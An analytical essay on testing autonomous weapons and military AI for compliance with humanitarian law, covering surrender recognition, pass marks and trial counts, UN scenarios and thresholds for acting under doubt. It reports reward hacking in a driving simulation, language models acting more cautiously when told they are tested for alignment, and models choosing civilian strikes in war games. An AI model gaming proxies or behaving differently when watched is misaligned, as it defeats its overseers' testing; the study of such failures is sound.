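An army needs recordings of surrenders to train its drones to recognize them. If surrenders occur once in a thousand engagements, a random collection of a thousand recordings will contain one on average, and more than a third of such collections will contain none. The labels may also be wrong. If an army trains its software on videos of its own successful strikes, a video of a man killed with his hands half raised becomes an example of what to attack. Staged surrenders can fill part of the gap, but actors are cleaner, calmer and easier to see than people after a week of shellfire.

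Designers may also reward the wrong thing. They want lawful military advantage, which is hard to measure, so they are likely to use a proxy such as hits or destroyed vehicles. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested software that pursues such proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In one simulation, the software controlled a car joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into the traffic. Larger networks learned to stop the car before it joined and keep it there, which raised the average speed because a merging car slows the many cars already on the road. Across the study, more capable software often scored better on the proxy and worse on the real goal.

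Neither experiment involved a weapon. The findings on scarce categories probably apply quite directly to drones that recognise targets by camera, since that is also image classification, though battlefield images are poorer and the enemy is trying to deceive the classifier. The motorway result applies less directly, because a module that only recognises tanks cannot discover a clever strategy. The risk is greater for software that learns tactics in a simulator, for example to coordinate a swarm, because it can find ways to raise its score that the designers did not foresee. But a badly chosen measure is a problem even for a simple module. For example, the hit rate, which CSIS used to judge the guidance modules in Ukraine, goes up when a drone hits a man who is trying to surrender.

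Suppose the army understands all this and buys System B. Over 10,000 engagements, B holds fire about 109 times, and about 100 of those pauses are mistakes. An officer who sees this in the logs will reasonably ask the manufacturer to reduce the unnecessary pauses. The easiest way is to change the software to require stronger evidence of surrender before it holds fire. Accuracy improves with each update, but after enough updates System B behaves like System A.

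This can happen without anyone being callous, because the two kinds of error leave different evidence. A truck that the drone wrongly spared may shell the unit the next day, but a soldier killed while surrendering cannot report the error, and his own side may never learn how he died. Petrov's false alarm, by contrast, was obvious because no missiles arrived. A commission investigated, and the programmers had to correct the fault. The legal review of significant modifications, which the Geneva experts dropped from their text, might not have stopped this, because a manufacturer could describe each small reduction in pauses as routine tuning.

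### Force to the full extent of the law

Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons even assuming the weapons comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers do. They point out that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Soldiers and commanders use less force than they may, sometimes out of compassion and sometimes for no reason they could explain. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever meets its conditions. If armies replaced soldiers with such weapons, they could end up always using all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

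The two authors attach more importance to choice than to kindness. They hold that human dignity includes the belief that nobody's fate is settled in advance, whether that person is the soldier who might refuse to shoot or the enemy who might hope for that refusal. Once a weapon operates without human control, neither can believe that a person will have a change of heart. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, made a related point when he wrote that autonomous weapons remove the moments in which a killing is "lawful, but it's awful".

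The prediction about force is less certain than the point about permission. For reasons unrelated to mercy, armies already use less force than the law permits. They may have limited ammunition or other priorities, or want to keep a bridge for their own use. A commander can also program a drone to attack only vehicles, or only within one valley, which restricts it more than the law requires. But cheap drones weaken the limit that scarce ammunition imposes. An army with thousands of drones that need no pilot may have little reason not to use one on a single man running away from the fighting, whereas nobody would waste a scarce munition on him.

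Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine might one day imitate human restraint, which would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build one. Such mercy would also be scripted, so their concern about choice would partly remain. The enemy soldier might care more about surviving than about whether the decision was spontaneous. A rule to spare unarmed men who are running away would have saved Orwell's soldier. But it would save people only in situations that somebody had anticipated, and an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it by having men run unarmed to a hidden machine gun.

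The paper draws a sharper line at decision-support systems than its argument easily supports. It accepts that operators may defer to software that proposes targets, but considers it enough that a human can still refuse. On this view, a soldier who approves every suggestion has kept the freedom that matters. That may be true for his dignity as a moral agent, but if he never refuses, his freedom to do so makes no difference to how much force the proposed targets face.

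### Are human soldiers any better?

An obvious objection to Orwell's story is that soldiers who are free to spare an enemy are also free to be cruel. Orwell (1943) wrote in *Looking back on the Spanish war* that the Republicans committed some atrocities in the same war and the Fascists committed far more. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that anger and cruelty can lead soldiers to break the law, which is one reason they rest their case on choice and not on compassion. This only partly avoids the objection, because if choice is valuable partly for sparing some people whom the law would let soldiers kill, a fair account must also include the people whom soldiers chose to kill unlawfully.

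Error may be a bigger problem than cruelty. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), the legal scholars Trabucco and Heller complain that the debate dwells on the limits of machines and ignores those of soldiers. According to figures they cite, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and accounted for 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles destroyed. They also attribute nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war to misidentification. That figure probably covers only casualties caused by American-led forces, since insurgents' bombs also killed and wounded a great many civilians.

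Noise, heat, exhaustion and fear impair judgment, and a soldier who expects enemies tends to see them. Trabucco and Heller describe an experiment in which people who had a gun available to use were more likely to identify objects in other people's hands as guns. They connect this with an incident in a part of Afghanistan where insurgents had attacked Americans before. American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass with sickles. The women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers took them for men and their sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one of them and wounded four, who were between six and seventeen years old.

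A machine would have had advantages there. It does not get tired or fear for its life, so it could have flown closer and watched for another ten minutes. Trabucco and Heller conclude that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the rule of distinction better than soldiers in at least some situations. They consider recognising surrender one of the easier tasks, because the machine needs only to detect a white flag or raised hands. But they accept that machines lag behind people in judgment, and they suggest confining autonomous attacks to categories of target that are unquestionably lawful.

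Some of the advantages they claim for machines are doubtful. They write that a machine, unlike a soldier, will not assume that a vehicle is military just because it expects to find the enemy, but a classifier can acquire much the same expectation from its training data. If 999 of every 1,000 people in the data were lawful targets, the software will start by treating the next person as one too, and System A never departs from that starting point. They also cite a security scanner that detects weapons on people passing through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. If that rate held for everyone, and 10 people in a crowd of 10,000 were armed, the scanner would wrongly flag about 500 unarmed people. It is also much easier to observe someone in a doorway than in a field of tall grass.

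Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons. They propose one in which researchers break each legal rule down into mental tasks, measure how well people and machines perform them, and work out when each does better. For the women with the sickles, the tasks would include recognising civilian clothing, telling grass-cutting from digging a trench, and telling a sickle from a rifle. This would be a better basis for decisions than Orwell's mercy or the Gulf War figures, neither of which compares a soldier and a machine on the same task. It could test the judgments that the law requires and, with more difficulty, the evaluation of proportionality. It could not measure how much optional restraint an army would lose, because the law provides no standard for scoring it.

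Average results also wouldn't show how errors spread. In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. The staff at one centre obeyed, while the staff at the others recognised a mistake. Thirty copies of the same program, given the same order and the same data, would probably all have reacted alike. An army can correct a fault in every copy with one update, which it can't do with soldiers. But if the program fails to recognise one way of surrendering, every drone running it will make the same mistake until someone notices the fault.

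## What should a system be tested on before it is fielded?

The best time to notice such a fault is before the army fields the drone, but an ordinary acceptance test would probably miss it. If one engagement in a thousand involves a surrender, a trial of 500 typical engagements will more likely than not include none. Under a scenario coverage requirement, testers would have to include such rare situations.

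No treaty sets out a procedure for testing military AI before it is fielded, but a workable one would have five steps. First, the state would write down the conditions in which it intends to use the system. Second, it would list the situations that can arise in those conditions. Third, it would add rare situations to which the law gives special weight. Fourth, it would set a pass mark for each situation. Fifth, after the tests, it would publish the results or file them with someone outside the programme.

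### Drawing up the list

For the drone that hunts pickup trucks, the conditions might be one valley, in summer, by daylight, for up to two hours, with the enemy jamming its radio. They should also include the exact software and hardware, because engineers often compress software to fit it on a small computer, and compression can change how it behaves. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, on military decisions. Storing one small model's internal numbers in 4 bits each instead of 16 cut the share of its decisions that complied with IHL from 31% to 7.5%. Another model's share fell from 35% to 12%. Both models did poorly even before compression, but a state that tests only the full version won't know how the compressed one behaves.

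A written statement of use also makes any change in use obvious. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) gives the example of Project Maven, an American system that began as a tool for analysing video. Operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. Good results in video analysis would not have been evidence that it was fit for targeting.

The ordinary situations follow from the conditions, and soldiers who know the terrain will think of more of them than engineers will. A farming valley has tractors, abandoned cars and people carrying long tools. The rare situations come mostly from the law:

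- **Surrender:** soldiers raise their hands, wave a cloth or drop their weapons. Sometimes only half of a group gives up, or a man surrenders when the drone has already begun its dive.
- **Wounds:** a soldier crawls, lies still, or hangs between two comrades who are still fighting.
- **Children:** a child stands among adults, or is the only person near the truck. Software that has mostly seen adults may misjudge a smaller body's distance or posture.
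- **Medical units:** medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so a rifle beside an ambulance does not make it a target. Even a medical unit that the enemy misuses for attacks loses its protection only after it has ignored a warning.
- **Deception:** the enemy puts out decoys, disguises its vehicles or pretends to surrender.
- **Lost communications:** the operator sees a family approach the truck but can no longer call off the attack.

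*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) suggests similar questions for software that recognises people by face, posture or movement. Testers would ask whether the software can detect that someone is wounded or surrendering, and whether disguises and decoys defeat it.

The list of test situations will never be complete. Nobody would have put Orwell's soldier on it, and Assaad and Dorsey think it almost impossible to compile data that capture every aspect of a battlefield. Good results in the listed situations are therefore only weak evidence of how the system will perform in others. The list should still include surrender, which everyone can foresee, and the state can add real incidents as they come to light. But it will still need a rule for what the machine does in surroundings unlike those of its tests.

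### A pass mark for each situation

Here is part of a test plan for the truck-hunting drone. The failure rates are invented, since the law supplies none.

| Situation | Correct response | Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers beside the truck surrender | Hold fire | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| The truck carries wounded under a red cross or red crescent | Hold fire | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
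| A family is using the same model of truck | Hold fire | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| The radio link fails near the edge of the valley | Stay inside the valley | 1 in 300 | about 900 |
| Soldiers are driving the truck to the front | Attack | 1 in 10 | about 30 |

The system that was 99.9% accurate but never recognised a surrender would fail the first row, however many trucks it destroyed. An average would let the destroyed trucks offset that failure, and the army could raise the average without changing the software by adding easy trials.

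An average score can hide a system's failures in particular kinds of terrain. In *WARBENCH*, Li and colleagues scored the tactical quality of each model's decisions from 0 to 1. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 in open country and desert, 0.75 in mixed and coastal terrain, 0.68 in mountains and forests, and 0.64 in cities. Its average, weighted by the number of scenarios in each kind of terrain, was 0.71. If the pass mark were 0.70, the model would pass on average but fail in mountains and forests and in cities, which account for 86 of the 136 scenarios. These scores measure tactical qualities such as timing and choice of target, not lawfulness, but an average would hide legal failures in the same way.

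The drone may be unable to pass the test in the third row, because a family's truck can look exactly like the soldiers' from above. That result would be useful because the state could then fit a better sensor, restrict the drone to places without civilian traffic, or abandon it.

The last row tests whether the drone will attack, because a drone that never fires would pass every row that requires it to hold fire. Such a drone would be legal, but no army would buy it, so a manufacturer has an incentive to use a cautious setting for the tests that require holding fire and an aggressive one for the attack tests. The rule should require the same settings in every test and in the field.

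The pass mark only decides whether the army may field the system. Some people will object that allowing any failure rate above zero licenses a certain number of unlawful killings, but a commander who knows that people have surrendered still may not attack them, however well the system did in its tests. A system without a pass mark also has a failure rate, but nobody has measured it.

### How many trials are enough?

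If a system has a probability *p* of wrongly attacking a surrendering person in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of completing 100 without a failure, so passing 100 test encounters is very weak evidence that a system is safe.

Testers therefore ask how long a clean run must be before a system that bad would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So

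*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 30 clean trials the true rate could still be about 10%, and after 300 it could be 1%. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 surrenders, testers need about 3,000 surrender trials without a failure.

If surrenders occur in one in a thousand engagements, testers would need a random sample of about 3 million engagements to observe 3,000 surrenders. That is more than the number of drones Ukraine produced in 2024. Staging 3,000 surrenders at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or roughly three months of working days.

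The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which makes it easy to misuse. If 20 actors each surrender 150 times in the same field, the testers have 3,000 recordings but perhaps only 20 separate pieces of evidence about how people surrender. With 20 trials and no failures, the upper bound is about 14%. The actors should differ in build, clothing and gesture, and the testers should vary the light, the ground and the angle of approach.

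A manufacturer could also abuse the test by repeating it until the system passes. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts with fresh trials. The manufacturer could then submit only the passing result, so the state has to record every attempt, including the failures.

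A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails only once in 10,000 encounters, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still fail the 3,000-trial test about a quarter of the time. If the plan had 20 situations with the same limit, the system would pass all of them only about once in 400 attempts. Longer tests solve this. With 10,000 trials for each situation, testers can allow up to four failures and still show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and the good system would pass all 20 about 93% of the time. But that requires 200,000 trials, which is hardly possible with actors, so most of the trials would have to take place in a simulator.

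### The United Nations scenarios

The *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, published in June 2026 by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is the nearest thing to an international list of situations. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina produced it with military, technical and legal experts. Its scenarios supply specific contexts, without which a phrase like "context-appropriate human judgement and control" gives little guidance. States can use them to examine their doctrine, train legal advisers, work out technical requirements or support a weapons review. The compendium contains no legal conclusions and states explicitly that it does not endorse lethal autonomous weapons.

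It has three volumes. The first is a user guide. The second describes a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta, in 10 land, 11 naval and 8 air scenarios. In the third, set after that war, Alpha fights an armed group on its own territory. Each scenario has a narrative, a mission with permitted targets, several ways to use an autonomous weapon, and a set of legal questions. Users can change the conditions with a table of variables, which gives a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version of each.

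In the scenario Land-103, Alpha's armoured brigade has reached a fortified Beta line in the mountains and must break through it on a front of about 500 metres. A reinforced battalion holds the trenches and bunkers, anti-armour teams cover the approaches, and a command post sits in a hardened shelter near the second trench line. The brigade may attack only positions inside its sector. Fog limits visibility to several hundred metres and weakens the sensors, but it also hides the attackers. The commander believes a delay will give Beta time to strengthen the line or move its reserves.

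An autonomous weapon could suppress the first trench line, destroy the command post, find and attack the anti-armour teams, or protect the engineers while they clear a lane. The risks include attacking decoy bunkers and Alpha's own engineers.

No civilians are present in this scenario, and the nearest settlement is hours away. But in one variant, the defensive line may contain a small military medical facility, with people who are hors de combat among the troops, and this raises difficult legal questions. Can the weapon detect them, and from what data? Has it been programmed to spare them? Does it keep checking during the attack, in case soldiers surrender or are wounded partway through? Did its training data include the red crescent as well as the red cross? There is also the question of denial of quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. If the weapon can barely see into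 the trenches, the commander needs some other assurance that it won't kill everyone in them.

These questions are meant for discussion, and a manufacturer could truthfully answer yes to most of them with a weapon that recognises only half of all surrenders. To turn Land-103 into a test, someone has to specify the fog conditions, the number of soldiers climbing out with raised hands, and the failure rate the state will accept. The user guide covers part of this work by suggesting that technical requirements, such as sensor accuracy, be derived from a lawful use. Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous system used for the same purpose. That would be a sensible minimum pass mark, but it requires figures for human soldiers, and Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison.

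Land-103 has seven variables with three versions each, which makes 2,187 combinations for each use of the weapon. Nobody will run 3,000 trials on every one. Testers could instead spread 3,000 surrenders at random across the combinations. Any particular mix of three conditions, such as thick fog, strong jamming and unmapped trenches, would then come up about 111 times, so testers would see it if the weapon always failed in that mix. But about a quarter of the full seven-way combinations would never come up, and the 3/*n* bound would apply only to the average across all of them, which could hide a high failure rate in any one. If the state can foresee an especially bad combination, it should give that combination its own row and pass mark.

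### Simulators and driverless cars

The 3/*n* bound from simulated trials describes only how the weapon behaves in the simulator, however many trials the testers run. Assaad and Dorsey argue that simulations cannot fully replicate the changing conditions of battle, and that developers may end up optimising systems for technical performance instead of legal compliance. Simulated smoke may be too even, and simulated people may fall too neatly. Testers can check for this by staging a few hundred of the same situations outdoors. If the weapon does clearly worse there, the simulated results are weak evidence of how it will behave in battle. If it does about as well, they are of some use, though no staged trial includes people who are really under fire.

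Makers of driverless cars also depend on simulators for rare events. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which a manufacturer must test its system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, and monitor and report on its cars once they are on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance on the rules covers normal driving, critical situations and failures, and includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible.

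The approach centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft, which took about ten years, sets no single performance figure. In March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

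The regulators who have worked longest on a comparable problem largely decided against fixed pass marks, with good reason. A fixed list goes out of date and lets manufacturers optimise for exactly what is on it, whereas a safety case has to address whatever hazards the car will meet.

But safety cases for self-driving cars rely on conditions that armies lack. Crashes leave wreckage, injured people and police reports, so monitoring can expose a safety case that was too optimistic, whereas the killing of a surrendering soldier may go unnoticed. In much of the world, a public authority must also approve the car, while an army would be judging the safety case for a weapon it wants to use, and it is easier to slant an argument than a number. Finally, enemies may disguise themselves to fool a weapon, which other drivers do not usually do to fool a car.

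A military rule could reasonably require both a safety case for the whole system and fixed pass marks for the few situations in which the law requires a particular response. Even for cars, the advocacy director of the motoring federation FIA calls the UN regulations on automated driving the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

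### Language models in simulated targeting

Some researchers have already tested language models, which armies are considering for decision-support systems, on lawful targeting. The results do not apply directly to a drone's camera, but they show what a test can reveal and how much its design matters.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had language models run six invented nations in an air conflict. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and each nation chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

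| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

An average would make even the worst of these models look safer than it is. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, less than 0.4% of the 252 actions that six nations take at three actions each over 14 turns. But all 27 of its civilian strikes occurred in five of the 30 simulations, an average of more than five strikes in each. An army that ran only three or four simulations could easily have seen no civilian strikes.

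The length of the test mattered too. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilians each strike on a civilian or dual-use target would kill. The average estimate rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A drone that will search for two hours should therefore be tested in two-hour runs.

Drinkall acknowledges that a menu on which half the options are strikes may itself encourage aggression, that the simulation leaves out uncertain information, and that there is no human group for comparison. The samples are also small. If a model had made no civilian strikes in its 30 simulations, the upper bound on its rate of such strikes would still have been about 10%.

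In *WARBENCH*, Li and colleagues tested nine newer models in early 2026 on 136 more realistic scenarios, based on real conflicts since 1945 with the names removed. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92% of the decisions where a legal constraint applied, which still means a violation in about one in twelve. The small model Llama-3.2-3B complied in 31%. Models that recognised the constraints more often also complied more often, which suggests that they mostly broke rules they had failed to notice.

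Military lawyers wrote the scoring checklists, but three of the nine language models under test applied them, so small differences between the leading models are hard to trust. Refusals also complicate the scores. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, though the violence was comparable. These refusals reflect the developers' policies on sensitive topics and are not evidence that the models can recognise an unlawful order.

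*ARMOR 2025* (2026) takes a simpler approach, testing 21 models on 519 prompts based on American military doctrine. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model knows the rules, but a model that knows them can still break them, for example by choosing to bomb a hospital in the twelfth turn of a simulated war.

### Systems that behave better under test

A system may do well on a test because it, or its manufacturer, has learned what the test looks like. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 language models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. The prompts varied the chance of success, public support, the economic cost, and civilian and military deaths. Half of the prompts also included the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

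That sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered it in all 20 models, in one case from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and starting a war is a different decision from attacking a truck. But an army that had tested only with the extra sentence would have had a poor idea of how the models behave without it.

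If every surrender used to train a drone's camera software takes place in the same field with the same clean uniforms, the software may learn to spare people in that field rather than people who are surrendering. Manufacturers can cause this without bad intent by adjusting the software until it passes tests at the same range.

To keep a manufacturer from tuning its system to the test, testers normally withhold the final test recordings and use each set only once. They can also take a public scenario such as Land-103 and choose the fog, the uniforms and the moment of surrender themselves. For decision-support systems, they can mix unmarked test cases into routine work. A manufacturer that fails often enough will still work out what the testers tend to include.

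### What the enemy may learn

The test plan should also include feigned surrender. Enemy soldiers who know that a drone must spare people with raised hands may raise their hands until it has gone and then pick up their rifles again. Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning surrender, but some soldiers will do it anyway. Human soldiers have always faced this problem, because they also have to accept surrenders. A drone can wait longer than they can before firing, since waiting risks only a cheap machine, unless it is protecting troops nearby. A man who raises his hands and then fires has lost his protection, and the drone may attack him.

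The state can publish the test situations and the pass marks while keeping the details secret. Those details would help an enemy much more, such as how many seconds a person must hold their hands up before the drone turns away, or which marking on a roof stops an attack.

Armies will still want to keep the test results secret. Conn and colleagues propose a public database that describes each kind of autonomous capability, its uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. Each weapon's developer would keep a much fuller record of its components, testing, training and deployment, and that record would probably remain confidential. This would protect secrets well, but outsiders could not tell whether a particular weapon had ever been tested on a surrender.

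A coverage requirement could go slightly further by making the state publish, for each weapon, the list of situations, the pass marks, the number of trials and whether the weapon passed. The state would also give the recordings, the settings and all failed attempts, under seal, to whichever body checks them.

The case for secrecy is also weaker for some test results than for others. An army has good reason to withhold which camouflage hides a truck from its drone, because the enemy would paint its trucks accordingly. It has less reason to withhold a finding that the drone attacks surrendering soldiers in fog one time in fifty, because publishing it would mainly embarrass the army and give the enemy little advantage on the battlefield.

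## What should a system do when it is in doubt?

Testing cannot cover every situation a military drone may face, so the drone needs a fixed rule for what to do when it cannot tell a fighter from a civilian. Soldiers already have a rule for such cases, but governments disagree about how much doubt triggers it.

### The law on doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. When in doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

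These rules leave gaps that matter for a machine. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, points out that Article 52(3) does not cover means of transport, because they are not ordinarily devoted to civilian purposes alone. The rule on objects therefore does not apply when a drone targets pickup trucks, although the rule on persons still protects any civilians who may be inside. Neither rule covers soldiers who may be surrendering. Their protection depends on Article 41, which includes no presumption for unclear cases.

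The duty in Article 57 to break off an attack begins only once it is apparent that the target is not a military objective, and a crew can have serious doubts well before then. For a machine, the simplest fix would be to apply one standard of certainty about the target from launch until the last moment when it can still abort.

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) recount that the drafters of the Protocol in the 1970s left open how much doubt should rule out an attack. Australia proposed to protect a person of doubtful status until that status was established in some other way. Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the protection to end once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected both amendments. They also refused an exception for buildings in places where opposing troops are in contact,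 although some warned that soldiers would not respect the rule there.

Britain now presumes that a person is a civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that this presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. Under Norway's manual, attackers weigh the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Another state's manual protects people until the armed forces are sure that they are not civilians. Articles of War's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), by Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan, concludes that states generally accept the presumption as customary law and agree that an attacker does not need absolute conviction, but little else is settled.

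From 2015, the US Law of War Manual denied that any presumption of civilian status existed. In July 2023, however, the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a "legal duty" to presume protection. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Nasu and Watts object that this goes further than the Protocol, because it applies even when nobody has any doubt. But the duty may demand little in practice, because "indicates" sets no level of certainty. A lawyer could argue that a classifier's 60% confidence is enough to overcome the presumption.

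The 2023 wording appears still to be in force, but the practice around it has changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also dismissed most of the staff who helped commanders understand where civilians were, though the department may revive part of the programme. With fewer of these staff, commanders are less likely to notice a reason for doubt.

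### A sliding scale or a fixed line

Schmitt and Schauss argue that the law sets no single level of certainty, and that an attacker may tolerate more uncertainty about a valuable target than about a minor one. Under their test, an attack is lawful, as far as identification goes, if the value of its intended effect multiplied by the probability of achieving it exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by the probability of causing it.

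The probability of achieving the effect has three parts: whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the strike will kill or damage it, and how far the death or damage will bring about the intended effect. Suppose the strike is certain to kill and the death is certain to have the effect. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *M* the military value of a lawful strike, and *W* the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be protected. The inequality then becomes

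*M* × *p* > *W* × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must exceed *W*/(*W* + *M*). If a wrongful killing weighs 100 and a lawful strike is worth 10, the attacker needs a probability above 100/110, or about 0.91. If the death would have only half the intended effect, perhaps because the enemy can replace the man quickly, the requirement rises to about 0.95.

The same formula would allow strikes on very valuable targets even when the identification is probably wrong. If killing an enemy commander is worth 1,000, the required probability falls to about 0.09, and at that threshold ten out of eleven strikes would kill the wrong person. Schmitt and Schauss do not endorse that figure. They warn against applying the formula mechanically and accept that mere speculation never justifies an attack. But a 9% chance based on a genuine sighting is arguably more than speculation, so their framework needs some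 other limit to rule out such a strike.

Two scholars have proposed standards for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Adil Haque's minimum for every attack is a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, based on evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence to the contrary. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls. Geoffrey Corn borrows his standards from American law on police searches. Attacks on ordinary enemy soldiers and equipment would require reasonable suspicion, attacks on normally civilian objects probable cause, and attacks on civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting a preponderance of evidence. Corn's fixed levels would be easier to program than Haque's sliding scale, but the machine would have to identify the target's category before it could apply the right standard.

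Schmitt and Schauss probably describe well how human commanders decide. But a machine can't use their framework as intended, because they say nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically. Software needs a number, and somebody has to choose it before launch, without having seen the target. A fixed minimum level of certainty is therefore easier to defend for a machine than for a person. Commanders could still raise it for a particular mission, as the US government did in 2013 when it required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

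### Fire, hold or ask

A machine with a radio link has a third option, which is to ask a human. Keep the weights of 100 for killing a protected person and 10 for missing a lawful target, and let asking cost 1, for the delay and the operator's attention. If the probability that the target is lawful is *p*, the expected costs are:

- firing: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- holding fire: 10 × *p*
- asking: 1

Firing has a lower expected loss than asking when 100 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 0.99. Holding fire has a lower expected loss than asking when 10 × *p* is less than 1, which means *p* is below 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.99, the system should ask.

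| Probability that the target is lawful | Cost of firing | Cost of holding | Cost of asking | Cheapest with a link | Cheapest without a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | Hold | Hold |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 1 | Ask | Hold |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 1 | Ask | Fire |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 | Fire | Fire |

This assumes that the human answers in time and gets the answer right, which is far from certain.

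If the enemy jams the link, the system can only fire or hold. Firing has the lower expected loss whenever 100 × (1 − *p*) is less than 10 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the truck is a lawful target. This holds when *p* is above about 0.91, the same threshold that the formula from Schmitt and Schauss produced. At a probability of 0.95, the drone would have consulted a person before the jamming, but now it fires, even though its software and its view of the truck have not changed. If its probabilities are accurate, one in twenty attacks at that level will hit something protected.

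This matters because jamming is common in Ukraine, where it is the main reason for giving drones autonomy. A doubt protocol can keep the threshold for firing at 0.99, with or without a link, by making "hold fire" the default when nobody can answer.

A weapon that holds fire also needs a planned next action. A quadcopter that breaks off its dive still has an explosive charge and perhaps ten minutes of battery left. It can keep circling, look for another target, fly home, or land and disable its charge. If the designers have not chosen among these, the drone may land in someone's garden with a live warhead. The protocol should therefore specify the fallback and the last point in the dive at which the drone can still carry it out.

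### The choice inside the threshold

The thresholds above depend entirely on invented weights. Anyone who sets a threshold also chooses a weight, whether or not they know it. If the system cannot ask, a firing threshold of *t* means that one wrongful killing counts as much as *t*/(1 − *t*) missed targets. That is 99 missed targets at a threshold of 0.99, four at 0.8 and one at 0.5.

A classifier with two labels normally returns whichever is more probable, so its default threshold is 0.5. Keeping that default means treating killing a family as no worse than letting a truck go. If a programmer instead chooses 0.8 because it gave the best score on the test range, a minister would find that decision hard to defend in public.

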